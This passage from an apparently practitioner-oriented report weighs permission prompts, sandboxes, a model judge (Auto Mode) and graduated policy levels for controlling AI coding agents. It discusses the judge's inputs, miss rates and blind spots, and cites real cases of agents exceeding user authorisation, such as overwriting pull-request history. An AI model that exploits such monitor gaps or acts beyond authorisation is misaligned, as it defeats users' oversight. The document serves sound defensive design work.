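violations without advice:         10,000 × 0.5%  =  50
violations left after advice:          50 × 20%   =  10
false blocks from the gate:         9,950 × 2%    = 199

break-even:                           199 / 10    ≈  20
```

The gate prevents 10 violations and causes 199 false blocks, so it is worth adding only if a violation does more than about 20 times as much harm as a false block. If a false block wastes ten minutes, a violation would have to waste more than about three hours and 20 minutes.

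The result is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Assumption that changes | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Advice prevents only 20% of violations | 5 |
| The gate refuses 0.4% of legitimate calls | 4 |
| Only 0.05% of calls would break the rule | 200 |

A failed deployment can easily take up a day of a team's time, so a gate on deployment would probably be worthwhile even with many false blocks. It is less clear whether a gate on the src/ rule would be. Someone can delete a stray file in seconds, but an agent may spend hours building a design that nobody wanted. The team should include those hours when estimating the harm from a violation.

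The calculation also shows why a narrow gate is useful. A gate that checks only deployment commands can't refuse an ordinary edit, so it has far fewer chances to cause a false block. The team should estimate both error rates from the calls the gate would check.

This method leaves out some benefits of blocking. In EviACT, blocking reduced the cost of each task, apparently because it stopped the agent from continuing with bad patches. An average is also a poor guide when one violation could destroy the company's only copy of its data. In that case, the team may reasonably accept many false blocks.

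### Why approval prompts wear people down

People approve almost every permission prompt they see. Anthropic's post on building Auto Mode reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto Mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

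The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so developers may be more careful in real projects. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the automatic alternative. Still, the drop during a session is what one would expect if repeated prompts reduce attention.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Prompts that appear too often can therefore end up giving no protection, because users turn them off.

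Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changes more often. Either way, a person's decision makes a difference much more often at the planning stage. This supports the team's choice to have someone approve a design note instead of every new file.

A sandbox reduces permission prompts by setting limits in advance. The agent can work freely within those limits, and the harness asks for permission only when a command needs something outside them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced this option for Claude Code, and in the company's internal testing, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. However, someone has to configure the sandbox whenever the agent needs access to something new.

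Auto Mode replaces most prompts with a model judge. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. For most other actions, the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This makes it harder for the agent, or for text planted in a file, to get a dangerous action approved.

The judge uses a fast filter to flag anything suspicious, then a slower review to reconsider what the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised.

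| Version | Harmless calls blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and review | 0.4% | 17% |

The break-even method also applies to this choice. If 0.5% of calls were dangerous, the review would prevent about 806 false blocks in every 10,000 calls but let through about five more dangerous actions. Using the filter alone would be worthwhile only if a missed action did at least about 155 times as much harm as a false block. This ratio is very uncertain because the miss rates come from just 52 actions.

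In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), which doesn't clearly authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

Auto Mode wouldn't enforce either of the team's rules by itself. It normally lets the agent create files inside the project without consulting the judge, so it wouldn't check for a design note. Its default rules cover production deployments, but the judge doesn't receive the results of the agent's tools, so it can't reliably determine whether the tests passed. The team would still need its hook for src/ and its continuous-integration gate for deployment.

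### From logging to blocking

A team can introduce a rule gradually, because there are steps between advice and an absolute block. Sentinel, a policy tool from HashiCorp, checks planned changes to servers and networks at one of three levels. An advisory policy only reports a failure, a soft-mandatory policy blocks the change unless an authorised person overrides it, and a hard-mandatory policy always blocks it. OPA Gatekeeper checks requests to Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. It can record a violation without interfering, warn the user or deny the request.

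Together, these tools suggest four levels for the src/ rule.

| Level | What happens without an approved note | What the team can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The agent creates the file, and the harness records the violation | How often agents break the rule, and which legitimate files a gate would stop |
| Warn | The agent creates the file and receives a message | Whether the message changes what the agent does next |
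| Block with override | The agent can create the file only if an authorised person makes an exception | Which refusals people consider wrong |
| Block | The agent can't create the file | How agents react to a firm refusal |

*Constraints That Bite*, an article for teams that use AI coding assistants, argues that every rule should start as advice. The team first writes the rule down precisely, which often exposes disagreements about what it means. Then a model reviews each pull request against the rule while the team watches for mistakes. The team turns the rule into an automatic block only after it has dealt with the difficult cases.

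The article warns that developers who meet a bad block learn to suppress warnings without reading them, and that this habit can undermine good rules too. It also argues that a rule that needs judgement, such as keeping functions easy to understand, should stay with a model reviewer permanently. This is a practitioner's opinion, not an experiment, but it fits the evidence on faulty gates. For example, replaying old conversations exposed the faulty payment rule in NOMOS before it could affect a customer.

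The team also has to decide how long to observe. Suppose it logs the src/ rule and finds no legitimate call that the gate would have refused. If the true rate of false blocks were 2%, the chance of seeing none in 149 independent legitimate calls would be just under 5% (0.98^149). The team therefore needs about 150 legitimate calls with no false blocks before it can reasonably rule out a rate of 2% or more. Twenty such calls would be weak evidence, because at a 2% rate the chance of seeing no false blocks would still be about 67%.

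Logging can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal, so the team should watch the first blocked runs closely. It should also monitor overrides. If people override most refusals, the rule may be too strict, or they may be clicking through without reading, as they do with permission prompts. As with approvals, the agent must not be able to grant an override itself.

Starting with logs makes sense only when the team can tolerate the violations being logged. A stray source file does little harm and can show the team that a rule needs work. For irreversible actions, such as deleting a production database, the team should block from the start, let a named person make exceptions, and relax the rule if the recorded refusals show that it is too strict.
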